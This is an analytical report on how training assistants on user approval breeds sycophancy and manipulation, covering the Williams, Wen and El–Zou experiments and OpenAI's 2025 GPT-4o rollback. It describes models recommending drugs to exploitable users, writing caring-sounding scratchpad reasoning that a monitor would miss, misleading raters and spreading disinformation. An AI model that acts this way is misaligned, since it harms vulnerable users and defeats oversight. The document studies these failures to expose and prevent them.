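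| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Sycophancy, quiz answers | Sycophancy, feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2 per cent exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

When every user was exploitable, two of the scores rose noticeably, but not enough to indicate that the chatbot would recommend heroin. When only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, none of the scores rose. Adding safety data made the model score better than the original even though it was still harmful in therapy conversations, so a developer who relied on these tests would be more confident about releasing it than before.

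The tests missed the problem because their quiz questions are nothing like the conversations in which the model misbehaves, such as those that include notes about a dependent patient. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but this one came from ordinary users' ratings.

A judge model detected most of the blatant harm in therapy and political conversations when they resembled those used in training. But only the developer has the training conversations, so an outside tester would have to guess which users to imitate.

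### Reasoning that justifies the reward

Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and a developer might hope to find signs of manipulation there. Williams and colleagues took a model trained on therapy conversations, in which 10 per cent of users were exploitable, and asked it to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. The model hadn't used a scratchpad during training, so training had never directly rewarded any particular reasoning.

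The reasoning nearly always defended the harmful answer as good for the user. For an exploitable patient considering methamphetamine to stay awake at work, it described the drug as the only way to keep the job. For the same patient with independent traits, it described the dangers of relapse and included a plan to discuss other ways of coping. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do.

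Further tests made it as hard as possible to find a benign justification for recommending the drug. In one, the notes recorded that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die after taking it. Most of the 20 responses still recommended the drug, and only one advised against it. In one scratchpad, the model dismissed the doctors as wrong. In rare cases, the model wrote openly in its scratchpad about exploiting the user's vulnerability.

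These are selected examples rather than measured rates, and the researchers used an extreme prompt that repeatedly asked the model to explain its motives. They also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the calculations that produce its answer. The examples therefore can't establish that the model planned to manipulate anyone, but they show that a monitor looking for openly stated bad intentions could miss this behaviour, since most of the reasoning sounded caring.

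### What scripted users can and can't show

A weakness of these experiments is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful behavior. No real person approved these answers, and we don't know how many would. Williams and colleagues concede that a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that always turn out well are also unrealistic, but say they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does. Testing on real people would have been expensive and, in settings such as drug addiction, possibly unethical.

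I find this response convincing on the narrow question of whether training leads models to harmful answers when ratings favour them. Their other reply, that a small exploitable minority is enough, makes the result relevant to real products, since 2% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would be 24 million people. Such a group probably exists for milder harms, given how much people liked sycophantic advice about their own disputes. That evidence doesn't show that users would reward encouragement to relapse, and the experiments don't estimate how many would.

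A group's share of the feedback matters more than its share of users. At Meta, hearts came disproportionately from companionship and personal conversations. If people who seek validation give feedback more often than others, they could make up 2 per cent of users but a much larger share of the training signal.

The experiments also trained the model only on user approval, except in the runs with safety data and filters, and continued training until ratings stopped rising. Commercial developers normally combine several rewards and read samples of the output, so they would probably notice a model that recommended theft to everyone. They would be less likely to notice one that harmed only certain users or nudged people away from a booking.

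Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging users towards serious real-world harm came from some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback, including Chai. This fits their findings but is weak evidence that the training caused the harm, because companion apps attract people in distress and differ from other assistants in many ways besides training.

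### Real raters, misled after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from real people. The researchers trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then asked people to judge whether the models' answers to programming problems and questions about long texts were correct. People had between 3 and 10 minutes for each.

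Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers as correct rose by 24.1 per cent on the reading questions and by 18.3 per cent on the programming problems. The researchers hadn't set out to train a deceptive model. They also tried a probing method, which looks for signs of deception in a model's internal calculations. It can detect deliberately deceptive models, but it didn't work on these.

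This result partly addresses the objection about simulated users, because real people were fooled. It also makes approval a less reassuring measure of progress, since a developer might mistake a rise in acceptance after training for an improvement in accuracy.

Williams and colleagues argue that the problem should be worse when users, rather than paid raters, judge the answers. A model often has a lot of information about its user, so it can learn tricks that work on particular kinds of people. With paid raters, about whom it usually has no information, it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

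That argument works well for personal advice but less well for programming, where users often find out that the code fails. Training on users is therefore riskier than training on raters if the information a model gains about its users has more effect than what those users later learn about its answers.

### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether models become less honest when training rewards them for beating a competitor. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages and chose one.

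In the simpler training method, the model imitated the message that most of the audience preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict what the audience members thought of both messages. The models' instructions told them to remain truthful. The researchers then used GPT-4o to check messages for problems. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with the second method:

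| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

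Nine of the ten rates rose. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

The abstract's figure of 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media refers to Qwen, whose disinformation rose from about 17 to 48 posts per thousand. That is a serious increase for a news account. But competing for approval evidently doesn't always favour falsehood, since Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter in the same setting while its posts became more popular.

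It is also unclear how much of the dishonesty helped the models win. With the simpler method, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, although the pitches won only 0.08 percentage points more often than before. Such a small gain can hardly explain the rise in misrepresentation, some of which may be a side effect of training a model on its own writing. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help to separate this side effect from the effect of training to win.

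El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches written by Llama before and after training. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent, so improvements learned from a simulated audience can carry over to a real one. The share of misleading pitches rose only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent with training, so the result doesn't show that people preferred deception. Most of the advantage must have come from something else, such as livelier writing.

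I therefore consider this weaker evidence than the experiments by Williams and colleagues. But it does suggest that training for approval can make a model somewhat less honest even when nobody designed the simulated users to like dishonesty.

### Stronger models and longer conversations

Williams and colleagues, like El and Zou, trained only small models, which are far less capable than the best assistants of late 2026. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, because the problem lies in the feedback. Their Gemma-2 experiments showed no sign that larger models are less likely to learn manipulation, although the largest model had 27 billion parameters. A more capable model should also be better at identifying exploitable users from a few messages, which was the main difficulty in the experiments with subtle clues.

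On the other hand, stronger models may recognise harmful requests more reliably, and their developers put much more work into safety training. An 8-billion-parameter model lost its good behaviour within a few rounds, but we can't infer from this how quickly a leading assistant would. Developers could find out by repeating the 2 per cent experiment on a current model, using simulated users and not releasing the trained model.

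Most of the conversations were also very short. Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to their training method. They may be right, but in that case the experiments provide no evidence about slow forms of manipulation, such as making someone dependent over several weeks.

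A reward for return visits would be most likely to encourage those forms. Researchers can now study them without training on whole conversations, because a value model like the one built for Ash can attribute a visit to a single answer given days earlier. They could combine such a model with simulated users who become dependent, and check whether the assistant learns to treat those users differently from others.

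## What happened with GPT-4o in ChatGPT

GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, is the best-documented case of a commercial assistant becoming more sycophantic after training on its users' reactions. OpenAI released an update to the model on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered people too much.

OpenAI published two explanations within about a week of the release. The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The Wall Street Journal reported on how the company used feedback, in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). The accounts largely agree on the sequence of events, but how much of the flattery came from training on feedback is harder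 to establish.

### Millions of choices a day

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same message and asks which one they prefer. People involved in training told the Journal that this happened millions of times a day and that OpenAI used the choices to train GPT-4o, according to a passage from the article quoted by the blogger ziyunli. OpenAI internally called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

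Early versions that OpenAI trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on its internal tests of science and reasoning, but people used ChatGPT more. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that the rise in daily users was a "'wow' bump" rather than a small but statistically significant one. Flattery could explain this pattern, but so could clearer writing or a better sense of what people mean, since science tests don't measure those either.

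OpenAI cared about the rise because, by April 2025, the rate at which users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month. The decision was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT.

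### The update of 25 April

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one model when it updates ChatGPT. For the April update, engineers made many candidates, each trained in a slightly different way. OpenAI kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some users. Four employees told the Times that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

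OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each candidate before release, a step it calls a "vibe check". A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team thought HH felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, although its published rules for the model's behaviour already discouraged it and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI so had to weigh the impressions of a few employees against good test scores and an A/B test in which users liked HH, and it decided to release the model.

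The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if that discussion took place outside the formal testing. But the channel suggests that some staff had identified the problem before the release, which counts against OpenAI if a company is responsible for effects it knew about when it released a product.

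Complaints began right away. One user jokingly proposed opening a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, known as GG, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

Changing the instructions would probably not have been enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) cites Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who pointed out that fine-tuning a model to be sycophantic embeds the behaviour in its parameters, so nobody can simply switch it off.

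### Why the A/B test looked good

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A compliment that pleases someone at first may annoy them when it is repeated. People in the test also had little reason to suspect that the model was praising everyone, but after the release, users could compare answers online.

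The test may have accurately measured how the average user responded. The people who complained were OpenAI's most vocal users, and many others may have kept enjoying the praise. OpenAI withdrew HH so quickly that nobody knows whether the increase in users returning daily would have lasted.

Even so, the test is evidence against the view that return visits protect users from flattery, because HH did well on daily return as well as on users' immediate preferences. The test also gives good reason to call HH's flattery a dark-pattern outcome, since the most openly flattering version raised metrics that OpenAI cared about and its praise misled people about the quality of their ideas. The case is weakest on whether users would have endorsed the flattery, because the public complaints don't show what most of them would have thought once someone had explained it to them.

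### Whether OpenAI had trained on ratings before

OpenAI wrote in its second explanation that the April update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use of the ratings, because OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. Goedecke concluded that OpenAI had not previously used them for reinforcement learning.

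But three days earlier, OpenAI had said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one of the signals it uses to teach its models how to behave, and it did not suggest that the practice was new. The Journal's reporting also shows that users' choices had heavily shaped GPT-4o.

Most of the conflict disappears if we distinguish ratings from choices between two answers. OpenAI could have been training on choices for months before it added a reward based on ratings. A company can also use ratings in training without making them a reward, for instance to select examples for the model to imitate, as Meta did with predicted thumbs-ups. Most likely, OpenAI had trained on users' preferences for some time and added a separate reward based on thumbs ratings in April. This is an inference, because neither explanation gives dates or weights for the two signals.

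### Several changes at once

There is good evidence that the new reward contributed to the flattery. OpenAI believes that the April changes together weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. According to the Times, the teams that examined what went into HH concluded that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The timing is consistent with this explanation, as are the experiments in which models trained on simulated approval became more indulgent. OpenAI also had no obvious reason to blame its own training if something else was responsible, although listening to users too much is one of the easier mistakes for a company to admit.

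However, the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI thinks each of these changes may have contributed to the sycophancy, though each had looked beneficial on its own. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Such an effect is plausible, since the models trained by Williams and colleagues indulged some users and not others based on notes about each one.

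Changes that look harmless one at a time can do a lot of damage together. Take the earlier formula for the effect of a reward, with β at 0.1 and a model that flatters one time in ten before training. Suppose the existing rewards give a flattering answer 0.4 less than a candid one, and each of three changes to the training narrows that gap by 0.15 (these numbers are invented):

| Changes included | Reward for flattery minus reward for candour | Flattering answers after training |
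|---|---|---|
| None | −0.40 | 0.2% |
| One | −0.25 | 0.9% |
| Two | −0.10 | 3.9% |
| All three | +0.05 | 15% |

A developer who tested each change separately on 200 conversations would find about two flattering answers each time, compared with none or one for the old model, and would probably ignore the difference. If the developer added up the three small increases, they would expect a combined rate of about 2 per cent, but the actual rate is 15 per cent. Asking which change was the real cause makes little sense, because removing any one of them would bring the rate down to 3.9 per cent.

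OpenAI could estimate how much the ratings contributed to the flattery by retraining the update several times, leaving out one change each time, and measuring how often each version flatters users. Its post-mortem includes no such comparison and describes the diagnosis as an early assessment.

### The version OpenAI went back to

If OpenAI first used thumbs ratings as a reward in April, that change also can't explain why GG, the version from March, was sycophantic. Before the rollback began, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already conceded that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and according to the Times, GG was one of them.

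Training on head-to-head choices could explain it, but so could other causes, such as paid raters who preferred agreeable answers. Tests by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a good deal of sycophancy was already normal for assistants. The ratings reward therefore probably made an already sycophantic model noticeably more so.

OpenAI's announcement of the March update, reproduced in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), described the model as "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative" and clearer in its replies. The update had also improved the model's maths, science and coding. OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by rolling back further, so it made GG the default again for hundreds of millions of daily users.

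The backlash fell mainly on the more blatant version, as in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment. People publicly mocked HH for its flattery, and within days OpenAI replaced it with the earlier version, GG, whose flattery was milder.

### Training on feedback and choosing by feedback

OpenAI used feedback from users as a reward during training and to help choose HH from the finalists. It then gave that feedback more weight than its staff's doubts about releasing HH.

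HH may have been the most flattering of a few candidates that differed by chance. If so, much of the harm came from choosing among them by user preference and daily return. If instead all the finalists were trained with the new reward and flattered users about equally, the training was responsible and the choice among them mattered little. OpenAI could find out which explanation is right by running a sycophancy test on every April candidate it kept.

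The answer affects what OpenAI should change. Giving ratings less weight in training would make candidate models more candid on average, but a team that kept picking the one that brought the most users back each day could still choose the most flattering one. Most of the changes OpenAI announced after the rollback concern the release decision, including a commitment to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. On training, it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, and in August 2025 it said it had "changed how we use feedback".

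Long-term satisfaction is a better training target if the problem was compliments that users tire of, but it wouldn't detect bad advice that users never recognise as bad.

### The reported mental health crises

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant that he was living in a simulated reality, and a corporate recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions.

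His parents sued OpenAI, as did other families, and a court has since combined several of the cases into one proceeding in California, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*.

These cases are serious, but they can't show how often ChatGPT caused or worsened a crisis. There is no comparison group, and among 800 million weekly users many people would have become ill in those months anyway. HH can't account for most of the cases, because it was in general use for only a few days. Altman and other executives were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

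After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This fault could put someone in distress at risk even if the model had never learned to flatter.

OpenAI's staff had worried about this kind of harm years before. In 2020, the companion app Replika ran on an OpenAI model, and some of its users became dependent on their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues thought adults should be free to use such an app, but OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

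### How many users are at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and around 0.15 per cent show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

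Such rare signs are hard to count. If 7 in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, a program that detects six of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others would flag about 16 people, ten of them by mistake. OpenAI also warns about false positives and expects its estimates to change as its methods improve. Clinicians also disagreed about some of the model's replies, agreeing with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

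The estimates also date from after GPT-5's release in August 2025, so they don't show how common such signs were among people who talked to HH or GG that spring.

Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They said the people most vulnerable to constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5 to 15 per cent of the population. OpenAI's 0.07 per cent is the share of users whose messages show signs of a crisis in a given week. Someone prone to delusions may show no sign that week, or may never write about them. The share affected over a year is also higher than 0.07 per cent, unless the same people show signs every week. But most people prone to delusions may use a chatbot without any trouble, and neither figure measures how many people ChatGPT made worse.

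An A/B test could in principle measure that, but it would have to be enormous. Suppose a test gives each version to 100,000 people, and 70 of those with the old version show signs of psychosis or mania in a week. If the new version raised the rate by a fifth, the count would be 84. The difference of 14 would be barely larger than its standard error of about 12, so the team would have no reason to suspect a problem. Among 800 million users, the same increase would affect another 112,000 people a week. The same test would easily detect a small change in how many people liked the model.

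### A less agreeable model and the reaction to it

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. To make the new model less sycophantic, OpenAI scored its answers for sycophancy on conversations that resembled real use and used the scores as a reward in training, according to technical documentation quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report from PCWPlus, says the share of sycophantic answers in OpenAI's targeted tests fell from 14.5 per cent with GPT-4o to under 6 per cent with GPT-5. OpenAI's early measurements from real use showed a fall of 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among subscribers.

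A less flattering model could still handle a crisis badly. On OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the August version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 27 per cent of the time, and the October version met them 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI picked these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the scores don't reflect ordinary use. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations of this kind found 39 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the October version than from GPT-4o.

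Many users disliked GPT-5, complaining that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In April, they had complained that ChatGPT was too flattering. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers after the GPT-5 complaints, and Altman wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). The company planned to watch how many people used the model before deciding when to retire it.

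OpenAI also made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" in response to feedback, adding small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start". It said in a notice, copied into the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. That may be so, but if the model says "Good question" in reply to most questions, the phrase no longer indicates whether a question is good.

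The people who protested in April were not necessarily the same people who protested in August. People who find flattery embarrassing and people who have come to depend on it will both write to the company, but neither group represents ChatGPT's users as a whole. Those who depend on flattery also include some of the people OpenAI was most worried about.

OpenAI continued to use user signals in GPT-5, which consists of a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the company continuously trains the router on users' behaviour, including when they switch models and which responses they prefer, and on measured correctness. This use of feedback is narrower than rewarding answers for being liked, but it can still affect the tone of the answers if the models differ in how agreeable they are.

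### The return to user signals

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, writing that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Four employees with access to the company's Slack told the Times that he also said the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

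The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". Those who choose "friendly" have at least asked for warmth, though they may not want it for every kind of question.

In early December, Altman declared a "code red", this time over competition from Google. He told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT, particularly through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues interpreted this as a call to rely more on the same kind of one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They reported that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of that feedback and could now benefit from it.

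There are reasons for this position. OpenAI now had a sycophancy score to use as a counterweight in training, and it had promised to check for sycophancy before each release. User feedback also contains information that a company can't easily get elsewhere, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Whether the counterweight is strong enough depends on how much weight OpenAI gives to each reward, and on what it does when a candidate model has better daily use but a slightly worse sycophancy score. A target for daily users makes that decision harder to get right.

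OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The Times had put daily users in the hundreds of millions, which would imply several times as many people. Most users could no longer select GPT-4o without paying, so the share must have been larger among those who had the choice. Some GPT-4o users tried to build copies of it through OpenAI's developer interface.

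OpenAI said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. On 22 January 2026, it changed the standing instructions of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*. On 10 February, an update made the model's tone more "measured and grounded".

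OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant, released later in 2026, "directly reflects user feedback" on problems that benchmarks often miss but that affect whether ChatGPT feels helpful or frustrating. This could mean that OpenAI rewarded the model for answers users liked, that it chose the version with an A/B test, or that designers read complaints and fixed the problems users described. The last carries much less risk, because a person reads each complaint and can decide not to grant a request for more praise.

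OpenAI also checks users' preferences when it makes safety changes. In 2026 it introduced safety summaries, which help ChatGPT notice signs of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without the summaries. A safety change that users don't notice is easy to release. By contrast, users preferred HH but staff distrusted it, and OpenAI sided with the users.

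## Which remedies for fixed interfaces carry over to assistants

Regulators, consumer groups and designers developed the usual remedies for dark patterns on fixed screens. Lawmakers can ban a specific design, such as a pre-ticked box that adds a charger to an order. They can also require companies to make refusing as easy as accepting, or to disclose what a subscription will cost after a free trial. Companies can review designs before launch, inspectors can collect screenshots, and courts can impose fines. All of these remedies still work on an assistant's subscription page, but most work less well on what the assistant writes.

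### What the remedies take for granted

A ban on a named design requires someone to describe the design in advance. That is easy for a pre-ticked box, but a chatbot has thousands of ways to make people feel guilty about leaving. People would also rarely disagree about whether a box is ticked, but they often disagree about what counts as a problem in a conversation. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, labelled 100 conversations for problems such as flattery and overconfidence. An independent annotator agreed with them 71 per cent of the time on whether a conversation contained any problem, and chose exactly the same categories 45 per cent of the time.

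Screenshot audits rely on everyone seeing much the same thing. Shops that run A/B tests show different versions of a page, but an inspector can see most of them in a few visits. An assistant writes a new reply each time, and the models trained on simulated approval learned to treat gullible users differently from others. Even without such targeting, an inspector could miss manipulation by chance. On Chai, 13.5 per cent of replies to a goodbye were manipulative, so an inspector who said goodbye ten times would have a 23 per cent chance of seeing none.

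Design review depends on somebody approving the wording before users see it. A shop's lawyer can read every button, but an assistant's reviewers can only read a sample of what the model might say. OpenAI's staff noticed HH's flattery by sampling its responses, but the company released the model anyway.

Inspections also rely on a design staying the same between visits. OpenAI adjusted the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant twice within three weeks in early 2026, so a report on the January version would have been out of date by mid-February.

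### The software around the model

Sign-up pages, cancellation, notifications and data settings are ordinary software even when the product is an assistant, so the existing remedies apply to them unchanged. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission allegations that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made subscribers go through four pages and six clicks to cancel. The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. A regulator could impose the same terms on a chatbot subscription.

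Such rules could address several examples from Joshi and colleagues, all of which an inspector can document without studying the model. Replika advertised that "millions have already met their AI soulmates", while stating in smaller text that 10 million people had joined. Meta AI gave users no way to keep their chats out of model training. Some of its users pressed "share" without realising that anyone could then find the conversation. A researcher who turned off ChatGPT's data consent option lost two years of work because the system deleted the chat history.

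The model may write a notification such as "I missed you", but ordinary software decides when to send it, so a limit of one notification a week works regardless of the wording. Cancellation rules also carry over if users can cancel with a button. But if they can cancel only by asking the chatbot, a model that has learned to prolong conversations may try to change their minds.

### Why banning phrases achieves little

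Suppose a regulator bans chatbots from making users feel guilty for saying goodbye. The developer complies but keeps rewarding the model for messages that users send after saying goodbye. In the trial by De Freitas and colleagues, the teaser "I want to say one more thing" kept people in the conversation longer than guilt did, so the developer would still be rewarding manipulation.

The earlier formula for the effect of a reward gives a rough estimate of what banning one kind of manipulative reply achieves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model answers 96 per cent of goodbyes plainly, 2 per cent with guilt and 2 per cent with a teaser. Guilt and teasers each earn 0.3 more reward than a plain goodbye, and β is 0.1. After training, guilt and teasers each make up 23 per cent of replies. If the developer blocks guilt completely, teasers rise to 30 per cent, so the total share of manipulative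 replies falls only from 46 to 30 per cent. If the manipulative replies were instead split equally among ten wordings, banning one would lower their share from 46 to 43 per cent.

Similarly, in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, a filter stopped the model from telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, and the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

A rule that bans an effect works better than one that bans particular wordings. A ban on delaying users who have said goodbye covers appeals to guilt, teasers and wordings nobody has thought of yet. It also gives users the equivalent of a refuse button that is as easy to press as the accept button. To enforce it, a regulator needs records of many conversations to measure how long people stay after saying goodbye.

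Disclosure carries over to assistants easily but may not help much. Users can learn from a label that a companion isn't human and still not realize that its praise is undeserved. Joshi and colleagues note that dark patterns can influence people who are fully aware that they are talking to a chatbot. A more useful disclosure would give a rate, such as how often the assistant praises business plans that experts consider weak.

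### Where assistants are easier to correct

A company willing to correct its assistant can do so faster than regulators could clean up an industry's websites. Many companies would have to cooperate to remove the dark patterns that Mathur and colleagues found on 1,254 shopping sites, whereas OpenAI withdrew its flattering April update from every ChatGPT user in about 24 hours. However, a bad update also reaches everyone quickly.

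A developer can also tell a model how to behave. One sentence in the standing instructions can cover goodbyes in any language and in phrasings the developer hasn't anticipated. Instructions may not fully override what training has rewarded, so the developer still has to check the replies.

Testers can also check how a model treats users in different emotional states, which they can't learn from a cancellation page. They can send the model the same goodbye as a cheerful user and as a distressed one, hundreds of times each. Asking the model to explain its answers is less informative, since the models trained by Williams and colleagues usually described their harmful advice as good for the user.

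### Break reminders and warnings

Companies and researchers have also tried changing the interface around the conversation, but the evidence on these measures is still thin. According to PDN's *Prosocial Design for Healthy Chatbot Use*, an expert group at the research institute Data & Society has been mapping where the evidence is strongest.

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a pop-up that tells people in long sessions that they have been chatting a while and asks whether it is a good time for a break. The two options in the published design are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Joshi and colleagues classify the pop-up as a dark pattern because "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while the other option is small text and doesn't make clear that it ends the conversation. OpenAI's announcement includes no figures on whether the reminders shorten sessions. The company could find out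 by showing them to a random half of users, and could test buttons of equal size at the same time.

The study by Elangovan and colleagues offers some evidence on whether warnings change what people do. They built a browser extension that sends each exchange with ChatGPT or Claude to a rival company's model, which checks it for fourteen kinds of problem, including flattery, overconfidence and claims to have feelings. If the model finds one, a small coloured label appears under the answer, and the user can click for an explanation.

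Forty-five frequent chatbot users had the extension for two weeks. It recorded problems silently in the first week and displayed them in the second. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this awareness didn't necessarily lead to noticeable changes in behaviour. The extension flagged 43 per cent of answers in the first week and 44 per cent in the second.

Awareness would probably rise less among ordinary users, because participants earned up to $40 extra for giving feedback on the warnings. Unpaid users might soon ignore a label that appears under more than 40% of answers. The study also had no separate control group and was too small to rule out a modest change in behaviour.

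A reminder can help only if people act on it, and there is some evidence that a real break does them good. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Those in the two-week group also met more people in person, and their working time didn't change significantly.

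Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, not companionship. Some in the two-week group said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an assistant. The effect is small and self-reported, and participants knew which group they were in. But it suggests that measures aimed only at emotional conversations would miss part of the problem.

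The break had less effect on later use. Two weeks after it ended, the two-week group reported using AI less than the control group did. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the change in use didn't differ significantly between the groups. If two weeks without AI doesn't measurably change later use, a pop-up that people can dismiss in a second probably won't either, though it might still end a particular session.

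### Limits, personalities and memory

A session limit ends the conversation instead of asking the user to end it. Besides preventing excessive use, it could protect people from models that behave worse in long conversations. The American Psychiatric Association's *Taki a Break from Social Media and AI Chatbots* cites some evidence linking long conversations to more adverse events, probably because safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. Starting a new conversation after a certain length would address that risk without locking anyone out.

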